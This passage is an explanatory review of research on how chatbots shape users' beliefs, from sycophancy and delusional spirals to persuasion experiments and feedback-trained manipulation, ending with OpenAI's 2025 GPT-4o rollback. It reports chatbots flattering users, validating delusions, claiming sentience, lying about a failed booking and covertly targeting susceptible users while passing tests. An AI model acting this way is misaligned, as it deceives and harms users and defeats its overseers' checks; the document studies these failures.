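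A second feedback loop can remove this protection. As someone relies more on a chatbot, they may ask other people less and so notice fewer of its errors. The chatbot then seems more reliable than it is, which encourages them to rely on it even more.

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe how this reliance can extend to beliefs. Belief offloading means using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief. They count a case as belief offloading only if the AI's output helps cause the belief, the person reasons from the belief or acts on it, and the belief continues to guide them afterwards. Asking a chatbot to collect arguments about a policy and then making up your own mind is delegation, not belief offloading.

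In one example, someone asks a chatbot to help word a message to a romantic partner, and the chatbot adds that the partner behaved inconsiderately. The user concludes that the partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument, and bases later decisions about the relationship on that belief. Acting on the belief can also produce new evidence for it, since a partner who has just been accused may well become colder.

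Relying on a chatbot for one belief can affect many others. Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a person who accepts a chatbot's view of which news sources are reliable and then believes what those sources report. The person may think they have several independent sources, but the chatbot chose them all. The chatbot's memory and people's habit of looking for confirmation can then entrench these beliefs.

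This account is conceptual and has no data of its own. Its three conditions also seem to fit much of what people learn from a good teacher, and nobody can check everything they believe. Offloading becomes dangerous when the source is wrong and nothing else in the person's life would reveal the mistake. Testing whether reliance on chatbots grows in this way takes studies lasting weeks.

### Do chatbots lean towards the user?

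In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o instructed to argue against each participant's view, which should have made it difficult. They assigned each of 266 US adults one of 50 controversial topics. Two groups debated the chatbot for at least ten minutes, and for one of these groups the chatbot also had personal information such as the participant's age, occupation and opinions on related subjects. A third group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web.

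The researchers measured the model's final position by asking it to rate its agreement in light of the conversation. On a five-point scale, its rating moved by an average of 1.2 points in the standard debates and 1.5 points in the personalised ones. Participants' ratings changed by about 0.9 points in both kinds of debate, compared with 0.7 points among people who only read the statement, and these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The average gap between participant and model shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7. The gap shrank mainly because the model moved in 89 of the 166 debates, and mainly because the participant moved in 36.

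One participant defended compulsory community service by saying that a school requirement had led them to love volunteering. The chatbot, which was supposed to oppose the idea, replied that the story showed how a requirement can inspire a passion. Conceding a good point is reasonable in a debate, but participants noticed much less convergence than the ratings showed, so some may have thought they were still testing their view against a determined opponent.

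The result for participants doesn't necessarily conflict with the large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which chatbots moved opinions by about 10 points out of 100. That would be about 0.4 points on this scale, which is within the margin of error in the standard debates. Jiang and colleagues also recorded the size of each person's change but not its direction, so their averages can't show whether the debates weakened people's original views or hardened them. The experiment provides good evidence that the model yields to the user, but little evidence of how this affects the user's beliefs.

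Models also side with users when nobody has told them to argue. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was to blame in every post, but on average the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases. A Reddit vote is not a perfect moral standard, but someone who asks a chatbot for an outside opinion on a quarrel may get support that most other people wouldn't give. The rate may be different for newer models.

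### Does agreement make people more certain?

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a randomly assigned AI reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

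Participants then rated how right they had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who got sycophantic replies rated themselves about 2 points higher in the imagined conflicts and 1 point higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively, possibly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

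A difference of 1 point after a single conversation about one's own life is large. But the experiment compares two chatbots and doesn't show how the same people would have answered without one, so part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people less sure of themselves. It also measured what people said they intended to do, and they may have apologised anyway after calming down.

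The participants don't seem to have discounted the flattery. They trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its replies about 9% higher for quality, and were more willing to use it again. They gave more weight to agreement that, by Bayes' rule, deserved less. Other studies that Chandra and colleagues cite have found that some people who notice sycophancy become sceptical, while others accept it or even like it.

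### What the chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Moore and colleagues, follows beliefs as they grow over hundreds of messages, which neither kind of experiment does. It covers 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations that 19 people had with chatbots. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved whether AI is sentient. There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers used another language model to label each one.

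The chatbots often built on what users said. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation also tended to be more than twice as long. It is unclear whether the romance kept people talking or whether people already absorbed in the conversation were more likely to become romantic.

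Mehta and colleagues analysed what appear to be the same logs to find out who was influencing whom. Their statistical model fitted the data much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user, which suggests that the chatbot did more than echo beliefs that were developing on their own. They then estimated how much a delusional message raised the odds of later ones.

| Earlier delusional messages by | Later messages by | Average increase in the odds of delusion | Half of the influence fades after |
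|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.0 times | 2.5 messages |
| User | User | 1.5 times | 2.4 messages |
| Chatbot | User | 1.5 times | 0.8 messages |
| User | Chatbot | 1.3 times | 0.5 messages |

*The averages are converted from log-odds, and the last column counts messages by the affected side only.*

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence overall. This makes sense because once a chatbot has told a user that his theory will change physics, that statement is part of the text it uses to generate later replies. Sycophancy can therefore start a spiral, and the chatbot can keep it going by staying consistent with what it has already said, even if the user's next few messages are more hesitant.

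These results have serious limits. Most of the 19 people came forward because they felt that chatbots had harmed them, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't show how often long conversations lead to delusions or how they differ from long conversations that end well. Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages came from GPT-4o, an older model known for sycophancy. When Mehta and colleagues checked the software's labels, human raters judged that about a third of the user messages labelled as delusional were not. If the two studies used the same people's logs, they also don't independently confirm each other.

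### How common is this in ordinary use?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for what they call reality distortion potential, the potential to lead a user to form distorted beliefs. They found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In some of the worst examples, Claude validated elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

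This is much better evidence about ordinary use than the 19 logs, but counting "potential" can overstate or understate the problem. The analysis counts a flattering reply as a risk even if the user ignored it. It could also miss a belief that grew a little in each of 50 harmless-looking chats, because the researchers examined each conversation separately for privacy reasons. They did find some users who had adopted conspiracy theories that the AI validated and had acted on them.

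A rate per conversation is also different from a rate per person. For someone who has 1,000 conversations a year, a risk of 1 in 1,000 means about one such conversation a year, though the cases probably cluster among a small number of vulnerable people. The analysis covers one company's product, and two of the four researchers worked for that company. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. They couldn't tell whether this came from changes in the models, in the users or in who chose to leave a rating.

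### Would vulnerable people find reinforcement anyway?

Sceptics can argue that people prone to delusions would have found support for them elsewhere. This argument has some merit, because people also flatter and reinforce each other. Chandra and colleagues mention subordinates who always agree with a powerful boss, and teenage friends who keep validating each other's negative thoughts, which makes them more anxious and depressed. A chatbot might make little difference to someone whose alternative was an online forum full of people with the same delusion, or might even help them.

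But the objection is weaker for everyday beliefs, because random assignment in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rules out existing vulnerability as the explanation. The effect also held across personality types and attitudes towards AI. For severe delusions, chatbots in the logs seem to influence what users write next, but no study shows how those 19 people would have fared without one. Vulnerability and reinforcement can also work together, since a few agreeing replies may matter most to people already inclined to believe something.

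Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In experiments that Costello and colleagues published in 2024, about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, using evidence that addressed those reasons. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Chatbots that reinforce beliefs use the same technology and also adapt to the user, but this one had instructions to argue against the theory, so its conclusion didn't depend on what the user wanted to hear.

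These results don't show that an ordinary chatbot will correct a conspiracy theory when someone brings one up, or that arguing would help a person with a clinical delusion. Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that directly contradicting delusions often doesn't work. A chatbot would also have to hold its position for much longer than three rounds against a user who keeps arguing. In the debates run by Jiang and colleagues, a chatbot told to disagree often softened its position within a single conversation.

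## Do small influences add up over repeated use?

Small influences add up only if new ones arrive before the earlier ones have faded. Someone who discusses politics with a chatbot every month may be persuaded a little each time, but much of that shift will have faded by the next conversation. People in laboratory experiments picked up an AI's bias over a few hundred quick judgements, but eight weeks of covert political persuasion in daily life had almost no effect.

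### Accumulation and decay

In an invented example, a person talks to a chatbot about a new tax once a month. Each conversation moves them 3 points towards supporting it on a 100-point scale, and 40% of any shift survives until the next conversation:

shift after this conversation = 3 + (0.4 × shift after the previous conversation)

The total shift is 3 points after the first conversation, 4.2 after the second and 4.7 after the third. It levels off at 5, where the person loses 3 points between conversations and the next one adds 3 back. After five years and 60 conversations, the person has moved 5 points, rather than the 180 they would have moved if none of the effect faded. A survey taken just after a conversation would show a shift of 5 points, but one taken just before the next would show only 2.

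The 40% is realistic for political opinions, because Hackenburg and colleagues found about that much of GPT-4o's effect left after a month.

Other assumptions give very different totals:

| Change to the example | Long-run total |
|---|---|
| None | Levels off at 5 points |
| One conversation a week, with the same rate of fading | Levels off at about 15 points |
| A tenth of each shift never fades | Keeps rising, by about 0.3 points a month |
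| Each conversation adds 3 points plus 30% of the previous total | Levels off at 10 points |
| Each conversation adds 3 points plus 60% of the previous total | Keeps rising, by 3 points a month |

More frequent conversations raise the total, but only up to a point. With one conversation a day, the formula gives about 100 points, the full width of the scale. That figure isn't credible, because the thirtieth conversation about the same tax is very unlikely to add as much as the first.

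The last two rows describe a feedback loop, in which the chatbot argues more strongly as the person's opinion shifts. At 60%, the extra push replaces everything that fades, so the total grows until the person reaches the end of the scale. Influence can also grow if it leads people to use the chatbot more. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, for example, people were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

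Real chatbots adapt to their users' politics, though apparently only slightly. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, Princeton University, 2026) describes an audit with 160 ChatGPT users in five US states just before the 2026 midterm elections. ChatGPT answered the same questions four times on each user's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated how far each answer favoured either party, without being told the memory setting. With memory on, the answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's own party, mostly through what they emphasised.

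The researchers repeated the audit about a week after the election with 167 users. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that the lean was then 0.08 SD, which could more easily be due to chance. ChatGPT had also become more likely to name a candidate who matched the user's priorities, doing so in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the election. Personalisation had no substantial effect on this, so a chatbot's influence can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. The audits show that ChatGPT's answers depend on who is asking, but not that the answers lean further as a user's opinion shifts, which the growing loop requires.

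### How people learned an AI's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested such a loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, 50 people looked at each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

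The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. The network labelled 65% of new sets of faces "more sad". A version trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate, so the task wasn't too hard for the network.

The bias seems to have grown because the human answers were inconsistent. If a network can't predict people's answers from the faces, it will be right most often by always giving the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this with two artificial sets of answers, both 53% "more sad". The network reproduced the 3-point bias when trained on answers that were otherwise accurate, but chose "more sad" every time when they were otherwise random.

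A new group of participants then did the task alongside the biased AI. In each of 300 rounds, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. More importantly, they learned the bias themselves rather than just deferring to the AI. They chose "more sad" 50% of the time before working with the AI. By the last block of rounds, they chose it in 61% of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's response to those faces.

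People did not learn a bias from other people in this way. Another 50 participants studied the original group's answers and then judged new faces. They chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not reliably different from the original 53%. The next group saw these participants' answers and knew they came from people. This group's judgements didn't drift, and its members changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements.

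The AI had more influence than people did partly because its answers were more biased (65% compared with 55%). People's beliefs about AI also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot presented the AI's answers as another person's, the share of "more sad" answers that participants gave rose to only 55% by the end. It also rose to 55% when human answers were presented as an AI's, although similar answers had no effect when participants knew they came from people.

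A bias of 3 points in the first group became 15 points in the AI and 11 points in the people who worked with it. If every round amplified the bias this much, the gain would be far above 1. But the researchers didn't train another AI on the new group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether a second round would amplify the bias again.

The same kind of learning can make people more accurate. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that always gave the right answer reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Another algorithm overestimated by about 25 points, and people who worked with it for 30 rounds began to overestimate by about 2 points more than before. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had about the same influence. In a longer experiment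 with only the biased algorithm, participants' bias averaged 5 points and grew over time.

### From faces to political opinions

These tasks made accumulation especially likely. Participants saw hundreds of answers in quick succession, so earlier influence had little time to fade. They had no long-held opinion about the faces, no friends who disagreed and no way to look up the answer. A voter thinking about a tax has all three, and may not return to the subject for weeks.

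In an experiment closer to beliefs that matter outside the laboratory, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants picked the most likely financial manager from six people of different races and genders. They chose the White man about 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and more often afterwards. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead of the generated images did not choose him more often.

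But a stereotype about managers is easier to shift with pictures than an opinion on abortion or immigration, which people can defend with reasons and which may be part of their identity. The effect on such opinions would probably differ in size, but the general mechanism probably carries over, because people can learn from any source that leans consistently in one direction, especially one they trust. These experiments don't show how long the learned bias would last once people stopped using the AI.

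### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a field experiment in which political persuasion had to compete with everything else people do with a chatbot. Random assignment divided 3,160 participants into three groups:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, it covertly argued against the participant's existing view.
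- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

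If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the covert effect would be about 1 point and the overt effect about 9. The overt effect would then be very close to the average shift in the large UK survey experiments. This similarity makes the covert result more informative, because it shows that these participants were not unusually stubborn and that the policy was not unusually hard to argue about.

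### Why did covert persuasion do so little?

The simplest explanation is that the policy rarely came up. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and people may not receive the message if the chatbot waits for the right topic. If one covert argument worked as well as the overt conversation and its effect didn't fade, an average shift of 0.034 SD would mean that only about 9% of participants ever received one.

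Fading alone can't explain the result. If 40% of a shift remains after each month, an argument received at a random time during the eight weeks will keep, on average, about half its effect until the end. If every participant had received one argument as strong as the overt conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 SD, five times what Kalla found. The result would fit if effects faded at this rate and just under a fifth of participants had received one such argument.

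The covert arguments were probably weaker too. Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, which is hard to do covertly. If someone asks for help with a household budget, a chatbot can add a sentence or two about economic policy, but 30 facts in favour of a tax would make the attempt to persuade obvious.

Resistance is a less convincing explanation, at least in its strongest form. If people refused to let an AI change their minds about politics, the overt conversation would also have failed to persuade them. A milder form of resistance is more plausible, where people consider an argument when they are there to discuss a policy but skim past it when they want something else.

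If the problem was too little exposure, a chatbot that brought up the policy unprompted would have had a much larger effect. If the arguments were too weak or users ignored them, raising the subject more often would have increased the effect less, and might have made users suspicious.

### How far does the result reach?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. The experiment supports this conclusion well in the case of a company or government that hopes to change opinions through occasional asides. Multiplying the effect of a single conversation by the number of chatbot users would give a poor forecast.

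Tadepalli (2026) had argued eight days earlier, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that AI's success in studies was not translating into influence in the real world. If every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to highly persuasive AI, he reasoned, we should be able to see it working. The field experiment is stronger evidence than this absence of visible cases, because without a control group nobody would notice a chatbot that shifted support for a policy by 1 percentage point.

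A shift of that size could also matter if it reached every user of a popular chatbot. It is at least as large as the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice, although a vote is probably harder to change than an answer about one policy. Kalla's estimate is imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a shift of 0.034 SD is close to the smallest detectable with groups that size. The true effect could be zero or somewhat larger than the estimate.

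Kalla's chatbot argued against what participants already believed, whereas many of the worries about feedback loops concern chatbots that agree with users. A sycophantic chatbot supports whatever view the user brings up, so it doesn't have to wait for a particular topic, and the user has less reason to resist. Covert persuasion could also be stronger on subjects that people raise every day, and an average can hide large effects on a few heavy users.

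### Other studies that followed people for weeks

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes *Talk2AI*, a project in which 770 Italian adults each had four conversations with an AI, one week apart, in spring 2025. Each person kept the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) and the same model, one of four, throughout. In each conversation, the person and the AI sent ten messages each.

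After every conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. Most people who began with strong convictions kept them through the four weeks, yet many also reported that the conversations had changed their opinion, often with ratings between 60 and 90 out of 100. A person can find an argument impressive and still think their own is better, and Carrillo and colleagues interpret these ratings as a sense of having been influenced rather than a lasting change of belief.

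The title's claim that AI persuades "only" susceptible people goes further than the evidence. People who trusted AI more did report more opinion change, but they may just have been more willing to credit the AI with influence. The study had no control group without AI conversations. For the first three rounds, the software offered participants ready-made replies, including one that told the AI it was wrong, which may have helped them resist persuasion. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations, so the results may not apply to those who lost interest.

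*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports shifts that lasted. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a 9-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of these scenarios with a chatbot that covertly tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the initial rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

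When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately afterwards and was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings of the other scenarios stayed at about 5.4. The further changes in the two weeks after the conversation were small enough to be due to chance, so the study is better evidence that the effect lasted than that it grew. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening over time because the standardised effect sizes increased.

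Regression to the mean could also explain part of the shift, because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral conversations don't fully rule this out, because the average rating in them was already near the middle, where upward and downward drifts could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses excluded this explanation. Still, only 47 people completed the follow-up, and only 26 of them had any scenarios where the chatbot argued for strictness.

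Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people were unaware of the influence, although a person could notice that a chatbot was arguing for something and still like it. The persuasive chatbots had a weaker and inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, so changing one moral judgement did not reliably change a closely related one.

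*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* compared conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen people's political views, tried to weaken them, or talked about something else. The topics included housing, immigration and economic policy. The AI conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the study found no evidence that an AI could make them more confident. This counts against the idea that any agreeable chatbot hardens its user's politics.

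### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how often people encountered the influence. Every participant in the Hong Kong study discussed the exact scenarios they later rated, and the people judging faces saw the AI's answer 300 times. Participants in Kalla's experiment may have gone eight weeks without discussing the policy. One direct conversation could therefore have a large effect even if two months of ordinary use has a tiny effect on average.

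The topics differ as well. Few people have a settled opinion about an imaginary manager, and nobody has one about faces they have just seen for half a second, whereas many of the Italian participants were already convinced of their position on climate change or health misinformation. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that their chatbots had much less effect on support for Harris or Trump than on views about legalising psychedelics.

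Some of the studies also measured different things. A person can rate an action slightly less harshly, feel less sure of a political view, or say that a conversation influenced them, all without changing sides. The finding that AI did not strengthen political views may be compatible with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattery made people more certain they had been right in a quarrel. People who already hold a confident political view have little room to become more confident, unlike someone who is unsure whether they treated a friend badly and may have nobody else to ask.

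If fading works roughly as in the tax example, influence will build up most on subjects that people raise with a chatbot several times a week and rarely discuss with anyone else. Health worries and troubled relationships fit that description better than economic policy.

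## Why might training on users' reactions teach an AI to change them?

A developer who trains an AI on clicks, ratings or return visits rewards whatever raises those numbers, and changing the user can raise them. The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for a position because researchers told them to, but training on reactions could produce similar behaviour without any instruction. This happens quite easily in simulations. The evidence from real users is more limited and mostly shows models becoming more flattering.

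### Two ways to raise a score

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains the problem using a recommender system, the software that chooses which articles or videos each person sees. Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by learning what readers like or by making readers easier to predict, and it could learn to do the second without anyone at the site intending it.

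In an invented example, a recommender earns 0.5 points per step by showing a reader balanced articles. If it instead pushes the reader towards an extreme view, it earns only 0.3 points for each of the first two steps, because the reader doesn't much like this at first. After that, the reader has changed and clicks more eagerly, so the recommender earns 0.9 points per step.

| Steps counted | Balanced articles | Pushing |
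|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.8 |

The planning horizon is the number of steps that count towards the score. With a horizon of one step, the system never pushes, because pushing loses 0.2 points at first and the later gain doesn't count. With a horizon of three steps the strategies tie, and each further step puts pushing another 0.4 points ahead. The system doesn't need any concept of persuasion for this to happen. If training tries many ways of choosing articles and keeps the one that scores highest over ten steps, it will select pushing once it has tried it.

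Short horizons have a different problem, because the system ignores the later effects of what it shows users. Suppose a balanced article earns 0.5 points per step, while a misleading headline earns 0.7 now but disappoints the reader, who then yields only 0.3 per step. A one-step system will use the headline. A system that counts three steps will not, because balanced articles earn 1.5 points in total and the headline leads to 1.3. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon discourages influence that users come to resent, but it also encourages influence that makes them easier to please.

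### From recommenders to a general problem

Krueger and colleagues showed that even a system rewarded only for its next step can learn to give up reward now for more later. They tested learning algorithms on a simple game with two moves, cooperate and defect. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round and adds a full point to the next. An algorithm that counts only the current round should always defect, and ordinary algorithms almost always did.

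The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an algorithm in parallel and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. The algorithms then often cooperated, especially in large populations. They did this without planning ahead, because copies that happened to cooperate had collected more points by the next replacement and so survived. Similarly, if a company builds recommenders that look only one step ahead but keeps whichever has the best results after a month, it could still end up with one that influences readers.

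Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also caused larger changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Among recommenders more than 60% accurate, those trained this way caused larger changes than others with the same accuracy. The researchers built the simulated readers to change, so the experiment can only show that the training method affects how much they change.

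The researchers tried to fix this by moving each algorithm to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that the benefits of its earlier influence went to another algorithm. This worked well in the game but not on the simulated news site.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting a recommender's influence before releasing it. Their method has three steps:

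1. Train a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender.
2. Use it to estimate how their preferences would develop with randomly selected content, as a rough substitute for having no recommender.
3. Train the new recommender on a score that also counts how well its choices suit the users' original preferences and the preferences estimated in step 2.

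They tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so more profitable, if their preferences moved to certain places.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

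The recommender that planned ahead did best by the usual measure of engagement, but users would have disliked what it showed them if judging by their earlier preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. The penalized recommender's success on the last two measures isn't surprising, since the researchers trained it on them. A more useful result is that the penalty worked almost as well when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, which is all a real company would have. But the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company competing for users may not accept. It also discourages any unusual change in users, including one that comes from learning something.

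Two years later, Carroll and colleagues asked which preferences an AI should satisfy if it can change them. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and the AI is scored on his reaction at each moment. Showing him one scores −100 but turns him into a believer, who gives every later one a score of 100. Converting him therefore gives the AI a higher total score from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences, where the change is permanent. If the person would give higher scores per step in the long run after the change than they ever could before it, changing them is optimal whenever the AI plans far enough ahead.

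They compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each:

| Whose preferences determine the score | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so even immediate manipulation pays |
| The person's at the start | Can stop the person from changing their mind for good reasons |
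| Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on that path |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on altering how their preferences develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
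| Every set the person could have, each of which must prefer the AI's actions to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training on human ratings to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement. Their analysis shows that no simple formula identifies which cases of influence are acceptable, and that Bob's two sets of preferences don't determine which should take priority. It doesn't rule out AI helping people whose preferences change, as teachers and therapists do all the time.

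### Language models trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether this kind of incentive affects chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, then repeated the cycle with the new version.

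Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. It learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme, and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, developed similar problems.

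Most of this behaviour gets a good rating without changing what the person wants. A user who already wants to take drugs, for example, will give encouragement a thumbs-up straight away. One experiment came closer to changing people. Its simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience and they rated later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the harms, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic.

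It is also unrealistic to assume that every user rewards bad advice, so the researchers repeated the drugs-and-theft experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom gave good ratings only to sensible replies. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and give them that encouragement. It gave everyone else appropriate advice, because this combination is the best way to earn good ratings from both groups. In the main version, the background information strongly suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent, but the result also held without such strong hints.

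Bad behaviour that targets only some users is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model, probably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered its bad behaviour.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm during training. Adding conversations from safety datasets did little to reduce it, even when they made up 75% of the training data, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking experiment, however, the chatbot just switched from lying about the booking to talking the user out of it, which a filter is less likely to catch.

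These conversations lasted only one or two steps, so the long-horizon part of the argument is largely untested in language models. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. They expect harm to increase as training methods improve.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew is the best-documented case of training on real users' reactions going wrong. OpenAI had combined a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to the model's memory and its knowledge of recent events. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Two days after the release, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed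 the model's standing instructions that night and later restored an earlier version.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone. A small group of users liked the new version in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given different versions. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers and later called this the wrong decision. An A/B test based on approval could hardly have caught the problem, because the users approved of the flattery.

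In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to this version every day, according to four employees. So OpenAI had trained several versions and released one that did well on return visits. This resembles the selection step in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, which favoured long-term gains even though each algorithm counted only immediate gains. But users may have come back simply because they enjoyed the flattery, so the resemblance doesn't show that the update changed what they wanted.

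The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version OpenAI restored.

In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people eventually tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But it could make things worse if flattery gradually makes them more dependent on the chatbot, because a dependent user may report being very satisfied.

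### Do companies train chatbots on engagement?

Companies train chatbots on signs that users like a reply, and they closely track whether users return. There is much less evidence that leading companies train models directly on return visits.

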